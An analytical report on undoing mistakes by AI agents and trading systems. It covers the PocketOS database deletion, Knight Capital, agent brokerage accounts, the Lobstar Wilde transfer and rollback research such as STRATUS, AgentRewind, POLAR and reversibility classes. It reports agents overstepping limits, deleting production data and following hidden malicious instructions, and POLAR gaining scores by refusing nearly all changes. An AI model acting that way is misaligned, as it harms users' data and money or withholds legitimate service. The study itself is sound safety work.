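Early reports can also remain in the record after the facts have changed. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes an entry titled *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), with an AI-generated summary. The entry records the deletion of all the backups and "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. Anyone who used it to estimate irreversible losses would count a loss that was reversed. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported the recovery but wrote that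 Anthropic operates Cursor, which was a separate company, so an analyst who relied on the article would blame the wrong company for the product.

Two surveys report the share of responding organisations that had seen agents exceed their limits, but neither headline figure separates a deleted database from a harmless overstep. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA, in which 65% of enterprises had seen agents go beyond what they were supposed to do. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Zenity, which sells security software for agents, 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions, and 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

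The share of organisations affected would also rise as they used agents more, even if the risk per task stayed the same. If one task in 100,000 causes an accident, a firm that gives agents 1,000 tasks a year has a 1% chance of at least one accident that year, while a firm that gives them 100,000 has a 63% chance.

Hosting companies could produce much better figures. Railway now holds deleted volumes for 48 hours, so it could calculate what share of them customers ask to have back. That would give a rough rate of regretted deletions, including many that would never reach the news. It would miss deletions that nobody noticed within two days, which are the most likely to become permanent. Railway would also need a way to distinguish agents from other users, because its API handled the request that deleted PocketOS's data just as it would have handled one from an ordinary script.

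## Trading and payments: orders that can be cancelled and transfers that cannot

A hosting company can hold a deleted volume for 48 hours because nobody else has a claim to the data. In finance, somebody on the other side of the transaction usually wants to keep the money or the shares, so any rule for undoing it also determines who pays for the mistake. These rules differ widely, even between transactions that look similar on a screen.

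| Action | How the sender can undo it | What it may still cost |
|---|---|---|
| An order for shares that nobody has filled yet | Cancel it | Almost nothing |
| A completed share trade | Make the opposite trade, or ask the exchange to cancel it under narrow error rules | The change in price and the cost of trading |
| A card purchase | Return the goods or dispute the charge | Postage, time and sometimes the full price |
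| A confirmed cryptocurrency transfer | Ask the recipient to send it back | Everything, if the recipient refuses |

An unfilled order is reversible, a card purchase is usually compensable, and a cryptocurrency transfer to a stranger is irreversible. Whether a completed share trade is compensable depends on its size. Someone who buys ten shares by mistake can sell them within seconds for slightly less. A firm that buys hundreds of millions of shares by mistake pushes the price up as it buys and down as it sells, so undoing the mistake can cost more than the firm can afford.

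### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

This happened to Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight was a brokerage that handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The software that failed did not use AI.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its code still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares traded and stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop.

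In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused an order setting, or flag, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold what the customers wanted.

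In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, and would need to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about 7% of their combined value.

Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the orders were going out, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This rollback made things worse because the earlier version of the program contained the fault, so new orders set off Power Peg on those servers too.

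### Checks before an order reaches the market

Knight was already subject to a rule that should have prevented the accident. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block two kinds of order before they leave:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit that the broker has set beforehand
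- orders that look like errors because of their price or size, either singly or over a short period, or because they seem to be duplicates.

The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

Knight checked orders going into the router but had no adequate control on the orders it sent out. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not show the limit, lagged when trading was heavy and could not stop orders.

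If the positions had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. At the 7% loss rate, getting out of a $2 million position would have cost about $140,000.

A cap on order size would have helped very little, since the average trade was for about 100 shares. Caps on an AI agent's spending can have the same weakness. An agent that repeats a $50 purchase 1,000 times spends $50,000 without exceeding a $50 limit per purchase, so the owner also needs a cap on total spending.

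### Why most of the trades stood

Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades, but the SEC refused, according to Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial Crash* (2012), which cited the Wall Street Journal. IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market* reported that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of about 148 affected stocks. In those six, the exchange cancelled only trades beyond a certain price. The cut-off for the stock with the symbol CO was $3.22, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange*.

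Under these rules, an exchange cancels a trade because the price was clearly wrong, not merely because somebody sent the order by mistake. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* gives the thresholds that followed the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a sudden collapse and recovery in American share prices. The price had to differ from a reference price by at least 10% for stocks costing $25 or less, 5% for stocks between $25 and $50, and 3% for more expensive ones.

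By that standard, more of Knight's trades might have qualified, since 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10%. But exchanges have separate rules for events that affect 20 or more stocks at once. The *Clearly Erroneous Trade Policy* of CODA Markets, a smaller trading venue, sets the threshold at 30% for such events. If the New York Stock Exchange used a similar threshold, that would explain why so few trades qualified.

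The rules are strict because cancelling a trade can cost the other side money. Suppose a pension fund sold Knight 10,000 shares at $20 each, and the price has since dropped to $19. If the exchange cancels the trade, the fund hands back $200,000 and receives shares worth $190,000, losing $10,000 because of another firm's mistake. If it has already spent the $200,000 on other shares, it also has to find the cash.

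Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses from their technology mistakes broadly through the markets". Knight Capital's chief executive, Tom Joyce, disagreed. He saw no reason to endanger a whole firm because "some knucklehead" there had made a big mistake (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches*, 2012).

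Cancelling the trades would have moved most of the loss to the people who had traded with Knight, which weakens Joyce's argument. Easy cancellation would also create moral hazard among trading firms. As it was, Knight's shareholders lost 70% of their stake and other firms had to rescue the company. Knight also agreed to pay the regulator $12 million, a small penalty by comparison, in the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

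However, Knight had not been careful, even though it would bear its own losses. In October 2011 it accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system responsible, but did not consider whether it could prevent wrong orders from its other systems. Being unable to undo a mistake can make people more careful only if they realise that the mistake is possible.

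Since 2013, American exchanges have relied mainly on preventing trades at bad prices. They block trades outside a band around each stock's recent price, for example $18 to $22 for a $20 stock. In 2022, the exchange NYSE Arca filed a rule change (Federal Register, 2022) that lets nearly all trades inside the bands stand during normal trading hours. The exceptions include faults in the exchange's own systems. NYSE Arca argued that the bands could be considered better protection than cancellation because they stop bad trades from happening.

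The price bands would not have saved Knight, because the price moved by 10% or less in about three-quarters of the stocks. A band also does not limit how many shares a firm can buy at prices within it.

### Brokers open accounts to AI agents

Private investors can now let an AI agent trade for them. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the American broker Public began offering agents on 31 March 2026, followed by the broker Robinhood on 27 May, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi in late June.

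Robinhood's arrangement is the best documented. *Robinhood is Now Open to Agents* (2026), the company's announcement, describes a separate account where the agent can spend only the money the customer puts in. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. At first the agent could only buy shares and sell shares already in the account, so it could not lose more than the account held. Robinhood also introduced a virtual credit card for agents, with a spending limit that only the customer can change and optional approval of each purchase.

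The separate account limits how much money an agent can lose, much as a sandbox limits the damage it can do to code. But while a developer can replace a ruined sandbox for free, a customer whose agent loses the money in the account has to put in more to start again.

The customer bears the cost of a mistaken trade. Robinhood tells customers in its disclosures, "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", and adds that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents they connect. Its *Friday Agent Agreement* assigns the customer all gains, losses, fees and tax consequences. The company also warns that an agent's strategy may move quickly and be hard to stop in real time. The notification and the disconnect button limit further losses but do not undo trades the agent has already made.

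On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about trading by AI agents, including what liability the agents' developers would bear. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as limits on funding and order size, trade approvals or a way for customers to dispute trades. They wanted answers by 31 July. As of 13 August, the blogger elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, had found no public response.

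FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has said more about the risks but has not set detailed rules for agents. One risk listed in its 2026 oversight report is that an agent pursues a badly designed goal and harms investors or markets. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA asks brokers how they are using agents so that their answers can inform future guidance.

The market access rule still applies to a broker that sends an agent's orders to an exchange. The checks it requires can catch an order that is far too large or that repeats hundreds of times. If an agent misread its instructions and put a customer's $1,000 into the wrong company, the order would pass all of these checks.

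Default settings are stricter for trading than for code. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default so that users no longer have to approve most actions. Robinhood planned agents inside its own app that would ask customers to approve each trade by default, according to Finder. It has since launched trading by agents in the app. We would expect this difference if companies allowed more autonomy where mistakes are easier to undo. But a broker must also satisfy regulators, and an approval before every trade helps it argue that the customer made the decision. Customers who connect an outside agent can also tell it to trade without their confirmation.

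### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Cryptocurrency transfers leave even less room for error, because no exchange or bank can cancel one after the network has confirmed it. Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw and gave it a social media account and a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency. Strangers then created a memecoin in the agent's name and put 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, in its wallet. Memecoins are cryptocurrencies that people trade largely for amusement.

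On 22 February 2026, someone on X asked the agent for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana network's currency) to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent all 52 million tokens.

Early reports blamed a misplaced decimal point. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reported that the agent intended to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,000. The agent's developer, writing as pashpashpash, gives a different explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

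The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens and gave them to people who begged for money. Its session then crashed, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent read its old conversations and resumed this practice, but it did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

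The developer's account is the better evidence because Pash could examine the agent's records. That account also makes the factor of 1,000 less suspicious. At the prices implied by the reports, $320 would have bought between about 38,000 and 67,000 tokens, so we would expect an intended gift of about 52,000 even if nobody misplaced a decimal point.

This crash shows that restarting an agent can do harm, though people often treat it as harmless. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to write down important facts before shortening a long conversation, but the crash skipped this step. The new session still had the files describing the agent's personality and tools, but it had no information about the balance and resumed giving money away.

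#### What the tokens were worth

Finance Magnates valued the tokens at about $250,000, the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) at $441,000, Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) at about $442,000, and Pash at roughly $450,000. Whale Alert also reported that the recipient sold part of them for only about $40,000.

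The high figures come from multiplying the number of tokens by the price of one. That price moves quickly, which may explain why the valuations differ so much. It is also the price for a small sale, and there were far too few buyers for 5% of the supply.

Many tokens of this kind trade against a pool that holds both the token and a more established currency. A common rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so each sale lowers the price for the next. If the currency in the pool is worth M and the seller's tokens are worth V at the current price, selling them all brings in MV/(M + V), ignoring fees. If V is $442,000 and M is $44,000, the seller receives about $40,000, and could never receive more than $44,000 however many tokens they sold.

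The irreversible loss is therefore much harder to measure than the headlines suggest. Pash could not have sold the tokens for $450,000 either. But $40,000 is probably too low an estimate, because the recipient still had some tokens left, and Whale Alert reports that the price later rose by about 32%. The agent had spent only about $300 on the tokens it gave away, and strangers had given it the rest. The transfer could not be reversed, but the publicity happened to benefit the wallet's owner by increasing trading, which earned the wallet fees. By the end of the day the wallet held more than $300,000.

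#### A limit that strangers could raise

For weeks, Pash's agent had no access to money and could talk to nobody but Pash, who writes that this was "harmless but harmless is boring". Pash then handed over the wallet, but not because mistakes would be easy to undo.

Pash's main protection was to put only $50,000 in the wallet. That would have limited the loss if nobody else could add money, but gifts from strangers raised the possible loss to several hundred thousand dollars, at least on paper. A limit of $500 per transfer, enforced by the wallet, would have stopped the mistake without relying on the agent to track its balance, and would still have allowed the usual gifts.

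### Card payments and signed limits

Card payments give the buyer more options. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50 and allows 60 days after the statement to dispute a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. The card company can then take the money back from the shop.

Card protections mainly cover fraud and shops that fail to deliver. If an agent buys the wrong jacket with a card that its owner gave it for shopping, the shop has done nothing wrong, and the purchase may well count as authorised. The owner then depends on the shop's return policy. Robinhood says its support team can compare what a customer asked the agent to do with what it did, and help resolve disputes, but it does not promise a refund. Owners can therefore often get their money back after an agent's mistake with a card, but much less reliably than after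 a theft.

Settling such disputes requires establishing what the user asked for. Mastercard and Google developed a standard for this called Verifiable Intent, which produces a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses similar records called mandates.

A user who is present at the time of purchase can look at the basket and sign for exactly those goods at that price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs limits instead, such as a maximum price and a list of acceptable shops. The agent then presents the signed limits along with the purchase, so the other parties to the payment can check that the purchase is within the limits and refuse it if it is not.

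This moves the check to before the payment, as the market access rule does for shares. It also keeps the limits out of the agent's control, because any change the agent made to what the user signed would be detectable. If the user has signed a limit of $60 and the agent misreads its instructions and tries to spend $6,000, the payment will fail.

A signed limit doesn't prevent mistakes that fall within it. Suppose someone asks for waterproof hiking boots in size 42 and signs a limit of $150 at two named shops. The agent could still buy boots that leak, or the right boots in size 41 if the limit doesn't specify the size. Adding conditions prevents more mistakes but takes more of the user's time, and a person or program still has to translate the user's request into those conditions. If the agent does the translation and the user signs without reading it, the signature offers little protection.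 Experience with permission prompts suggests that many users would do this.

The record also does not determine who pays for a mistake. It can show that an agent broke its limits, which would help the user. But if the agent stayed within them, it shows that the user authorised the purchase, which could make a refund harder to get. A signed limit can reduce the size of a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer, but it does not make the transfer easier to reverse.

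### Do small stakes take the place of an undo?

In Anthropic's study of autonomy, cryptocurrency trading was among the uses in which agents appeared to act most independently. If people gave agents more autonomy only where they could undo mistakes, they should supervise this trading closely. Some of it may have been simulated, but the result still casts some doubt on the simple version of the theory.

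A mistaken trade is easier to correct than a mistaken transfer, even when both are final. An agent that swaps one widely traded cryptocurrency for another can usually swap it back at a small cost. If it sends the same coins to a stranger, the owner may never get them back. Robinhood's rules follow this distinction. Its agents can trade cryptocurrency, but Finder reports that they cannot transfer, lend or stake it (lock it up to earn a return).

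Waiting for approval is also a bigger problem in trading than in most other work. If a price is attractive for only a few seconds, an agent that has to ask first will miss it. Someone who wants to trade on such prices must either let the agent act without approval or not use it, even if the trades cannot be reversed.

The stakes may also be small. Robinhood said in its third-quarter earnings call that its agent accounts held more than $250 million (Chinese transcript in 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). Finder had earlier reported that about 200,000 customers had opened such accounts. That is roughly $1,250 per customer, or less if more have joined since. The accounts hold less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep on Robinhood.

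In the retry formula, a small balance can reduce the expected loss as much as a reliable undo. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything in its account. If the account holds $1,250 and losses can't be recovered, the expected loss is $1.25. The expected loss is the same if the account holds $125,000 and an undo works 99 times out of 100. A person who cared only about the average loss would give the agent the same freedom in both cases.

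At worst, the owner of the small account loses $1,250, while the owner of the large one loses $125,000 if the undo fails. A cap is therefore better protection against a disaster, provided that it holds. But it also limits what the agent can earn, because doubling $1,250 brings in far less than adding 5% to $125,000.

A cap also protects only the person who sets it. Foster and Sherman worry that agents trained on similar data could all make the same trades at once. If a fault in a popular model cost every agent account at Robinhood half its balance on the same day, the average customer would lose about $625, and all of them together would lose $125 million. Each customer would be right to see their own risk as small, so none would have much reason to pay for a check on the model they shared.

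Customers may be keeping balances small to cap losses they cannot undo, but the accounts are also new and start empty, so people may just be trying them out with money they can spare. A customer who adds more after a few good months would be relying on the agent's record, which is weak evidence about the risk of rare losses. Robinhood could learn more by comparing the balances of customers who approve every trade with those of customers who let the agent trade freely. If people keep balances small instead of overseeing trades, customers who let the agent trade freely should keep less in their accounts and go back to approving trades as their balances grow.

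## Agents that can undo their work, and checks on what cannot be undone

Keeping only $1,250 in an agent's trading account limits a customer's possible loss but does not make mistakes easier to correct. Developers also use two other approaches, both based on ideas older than language models. Some let the agent return to an earlier state when something goes wrong. Others sort actions by how reversible they are, so that software can stop the agent before it takes one that nobody could undo.

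### Compensating steps and learned resets

A database normally treats a group of related changes as one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. It often locks the affected records until the transaction ends, which is impractical if the job takes hours. *Sagas* (1987), by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, proposed splitting a long job into short transactions that take effect one at a time, and pairing each with a compensating transaction. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

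For example, a program arranging a conference might reserve a hall, book a caterer and then find that no hotel has enough rooms. It cancels the caterer and then the hall. The organiser can start again, but the hall may keep a deposit, and another customer may have gone elsewhere while the hall looked taken.

Chang and Geng (2025) adapted the method to language-model agents in a system called SagaLLM. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), SagaLLM generates the compensating actions while it plans the work, and runs them in reverse order if the work fails. A model can get both the plan and the compensating actions wrong, so *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes testing every plan in a sandbox first, partly to check whether its compensating actions have side effects of their own.

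In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, researchers had to put a robot back in its starting position after each attempt. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained agents to return to the start themselves. The agents also learned to estimate whether they could get back, and turned round before entering a state they might not be able to leave.

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) penalised an agent for actions, such as breaking a vase, that cut it off from states it could otherwise have reached. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a model to guess which of two observations came first. People can tell that an intact vase came before a broken one, but not whether an open door came before a closed one. A confident guess by the model therefore suggests that the change is hard to reverse.

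Learning of this kind takes many trials, usually in a simulator where mistakes do no real harm. A firm cannot let an agent learn by deleting live databases. In most recent systems for language-model agents, developers themselves supply the save points or the labels.

### STRATUS: keeping a repair only if it did no harm

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services without human help. One agent detects a fault, one diagnoses it, one attempts a repair, and one undoes repairs that make things worse. Only the repairing and undoing agents can change anything, and they never work at the same time.

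STRATUS gives the service a severity score, which is a weighted sum of its active alerts, its broken service guarantees and its failed machines. A complete outage counts as infinitely severe. Each repair then follows the same steps:

1. STRATUS records the state of the service and its severity.
2. The repairing agent runs a batch of up to 20 commands.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again, and keeps the changes if it has not risen.
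4. If it has risen, the undoing agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest.

The paper illustrates the rule with these examples.

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12, 18, 9 | Kept |
| Upgrade a service | 15, 22, 11 | Kept |
| Install a faulty version by mistake | 15, 24, 30 | Undone, back to 15 |

Severity may rise during a repair, since many repairs make things briefly worse. Chen and colleagues prove that severity is never higher at the end of a batch than at the start, provided that every undo works perfectly. To come close to perfect undo, STRATUS rejects commands it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones. If the agent tries to delete a file, for example, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult where a command affects outside services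 or an application's own data, and that STRATUS's rules may miss some destructive commands.

Customers can still suffer during a repair. In the last example, the agent shuts down every running copy of the service before installing the faulty version, so customers lose access even though the severity later returns to 15. The severity score also counts only alerts, guarantees and capacity, so if a destructive command got past the rules and erased records nobody was using that day, the score would not change and STRATUS would keep the deletion.

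Chen and colleagues present the undo as a reason to give the agent more freedom. Because the agent cannot leave the service in a worse state, it can attempt "ambitious, complex repairs". This is deliberate risk compensation, and it is sensible as long as the undo covers the harm the extra freedom can cause.

On two sets of test problems, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents. Those agents differ from STRATUS in ways other than lacking an undo, so the ratio does not measure how much the undo contributes. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, found that evidence for rollback and similar safeguards in agents comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with only one study from production.

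### AgentRewind: restoring files and context together

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the same agent with and without rollback. Before the model chooses each step, the AgentRewind system saves both the files in the agent's working folder and the agent's context, meaning the instructions, messages and results given to the model.

The agent can ask to rewind when it judges it is stuck. It receives a list of checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each one, picks one, and writes a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores the files and the context to that point and adds the note.

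The test had 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. After every submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed, and a run ended if the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewind | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
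| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

An incomplete rewind can be worse than none. If the context returns to an earlier point but the files do not, the agent's information about the folder will be wrong. Without the note about the approach that just failed, the agent may try it again.

One of the tasks shows why the agent needs to return to the right point. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, leaving six deliberately damaged ones untouched. A wrong setting caused the cataloguing program to overwrite all six.

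Without rewind, the agent tried to recreate the damaged files, but the copies did not match the originals and it met nine of the ten requirements. A version that restarted from scratch after each failure got the original files back but lost the repaired library each time. It restarted 26 times and met eight requirements. AgentRewind returned to just before the cataloguing, kept the repair and met all ten.

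Zhuang and colleagues also tested having a safety model review every action beforehand and reject those it classified as unsafe. This did markedly worse than no review with GPT-5.4 and made little difference with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. These results favour undoing mistakes over reviewing every step when work stays inside one folder. But the test measured only task completion, and the main purpose of a safety review is to prevent harm.

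The tasks also suit rollback unusually well, because many involve operations that the tools cannot reverse. In one, removing leaked passwords from a project's history permanently destroys colleagues' unmerged work unless the agent saves it first. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting from scratch lowered it to 70.8%. Retries therefore don't always help, even when they are free, because starting again discards good work along with the bad.

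### Going back but keeping the lesson

AgentRewind relies on the agent to detect when it is stuck. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a reviewer, a separate call to the same language model. The reviewer examines the work whenever the agent requests a rollback, and otherwise every four to eight steps. The next review comes sooner when the problems it finds are more urgent.

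If the reviewer decides to roll back, the system looks for the latest checkpoint without the cause of the failure. An earlier checkpoint would needlessly discard good work, and a later one would still contain the cause.

The system also separates what the agent has learned from its current state. For example, an agent might find a thermometer in the kitchen, carry it to the laboratory and then make a mistake. After a rollback to the start, the agent should remember that the thermometer is in the kitchen but not believe that it still has the thermometer. The memory therefore keeps the goal, general knowledge about the environment, the history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current position and possessions, which come from the restored checkpoint.

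Yu and colleagues tested the parts separately on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, using the model DeepSeek-V3.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 67.89% |
| Rollback without the lesson | 69.37% |
| Lesson without rollback | 70.48% |
| Both | 76.75% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 271 tasks, so the full method's lead over the lesson alone would be about 17 tasks. Across three benchmarks, the full method beat the ordinary agent by an average of 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

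Rolling back more often did not help. When the reviewer ran on a fixed schedule, the agent rolled back more often but completed only 69.00% of the tasks. GA-Rollback, an earlier method, rolled back about three times per task and completed 53.51%, well below the ordinary agent's rate. The full method rolled back less than once per task on average, though it needed about ten extra model calls to decide when to roll back and to which point.

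### The reversibility ratio

Rollback comes too late if the agent has already wired money to a stranger. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, therefore label actions in advance. Their four classes are actions that change nothing, which they call idempotent, and actions that are reversible, compensable or irreversible. They then define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as

ρ = (tools that change nothing + reversible tools) / all tools available for the task.

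If nine of an agent's 12 tools only read information or make reversible changes, those tools make up 75% of the total. Zhai and colleagues argue that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". If a user changes the request halfway through, the agent cannot withdraw a payment that has already settled, however well it plans.

The ratio is a poor measure of risk, however, because it counts tools and not how often the agent uses them. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a run of n actions should include at least (1 − ρ)n with unavoidable costs, but this need not hold if the agent uses some tools more than others. An agent with 19 tools for reading and one for paying has a ratio of 95%, yet half its actions could still be payments. The ratio also counts a tool that can pay out $5 the same as one that can pay out $5 million.

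The labels are more useful for deciding how far to go back. When a user changes the request, the paper's algorithm looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It keeps everything before that action, compensates for what it can, and replans the rest.

In simulated tasks such as organising an event or a trip, where the instructions changed partway through, an AI judge gave the algorithm's results an average of 3.07 out of 5. An agent that carried on under the new instructions without undoing anything scored 2.78. One that undid everything and started again scored 3.17, which was not significantly better than the algorithm. Restarting threw away about 11 completed actions per run, while the algorithm threw away fewer than one. But the algorithm processed about 17% more text than restarting, so it did not save computing.

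### POLAR: looking for a way back before acting

Before an agent makes a change, Kang and colleagues' POLAR searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse it. Someone who knows the business first writes down how each tool's effects can be undone, for example by cancelling a booking for a fee. An exact inverse scores up to 1, a compensating action scores less, and an action that cannot be undone scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks the change if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

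Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. The benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1 for handling each request correctly.

| Business | Models that improved | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| Telecoms | 3 of 6 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

POLAR improved eight of the 18 combinations. The gains came mostly with weaker models on airline tasks. In retail, it most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are hard to reverse but are also what many customers legitimately want.

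Another test casts doubt on whether the search for an inverse caused the gains. Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. Their airline list contained none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. With one of the weaker models, this restricted version improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Refusing almost every change can score well when the right answer is often to change nothing. They acknowledge that they have not shown a benefit beyond cautious refusal, and that their scores do not measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

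### Five classes for 536 tools

*Can You Undo It?* proposes Reversibility Classes, a common set of labels for agents' tools. It applies them to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software.

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | 333 (62.1%) | Act |
| R1 | The earlier state can be restored exactly | 31 (5.8%) | Act, then tell the user |
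| R2 | The effects can be put right at a bounded cost | 18 (3.4%) | Ask, or use a budget agreed beforehand |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 (7.3%) | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 (21.5%) | Never act alone |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are in R4. This share of tools is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, since agents may seldom use the most dangerous tools.

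The labels are still a draft. One of the paper's two authors reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, and agreed with 75. The reviewer moved 67 tools to a less reversible class and six to a more reversible one. Some disagreements were about whether an outsider might have seen the change before anyone reversed it.

Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas *Can You Undo It?* puts delivery to an outsider in R4, even if somebody can delete the stored message. Under the rules in the table, an agent could send emails within an agreed budget if they were classed as compensable, but would need a person's approval for each one if they were classed as R4.

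#### Why the classes saved no approvals

*Can You Undo It?* tested whether recognising reversible actions would reduce the number of actions people have to approve. It counted how often different rules would have stopped the agent in recorded runs from two benchmarks. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the rule based on the five classes would have produced 1,904 approval requests, slightly more than the 1,895 produced by a simple rule of asking before every change.

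All of the increase came from extra caution about web pages, which an agent could use to leak private data. Even without that caution, the total was 1,891, only four fewer than under the simple rule, probably because these tasks contained hardly any changes that could be undone exactly. Adding simulated backups of private files removed only one request from the ordinary runs.

The benefit of sorting actions by whether they can be undone therefore depends on the work. Coding agents spend much of their time editing files under version control, so a permission mode can let most of those edits through. An agent that books flights and sends messages can safely do far less alone.

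The class-based rule did detect more attacks. In 29 recorded runs, an agent had followed hidden malicious instructions and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The class-based rule would have required approval for all 29 actions, and the simple rule for 18. The class-based rule would have flagged the other 11 only because of its extra caution about web pages. A rule that required approval only for high-severity changes would have needed just 1,087 approvals in the ordinary runs, but would have stopped only nine of the 29 harmful actions.

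### How an undo can erase a colleague's work

*Can You Undo It?* also tested whether recovery works once somebody else has used the same file. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit and the colleague's work along with it. Safer methods gave different results:

- **Restoring only an unchanged file.** The software noticed the later edit and left the file alone. This protected the colleague's work, but the agent's mistake stayed in place.
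- **Merging the versions.** The software compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, it made no change, so a person would have to decide.

The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and dropping the table to undo the agent's work also deleted that row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a test that only compared it with the saved state would have shown a perfect recovery.

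Undoing an agent's work also went wrong in Git. An agent committed a change, and a colleague committed another on top of it. A standard command for undoing the latest commit then removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

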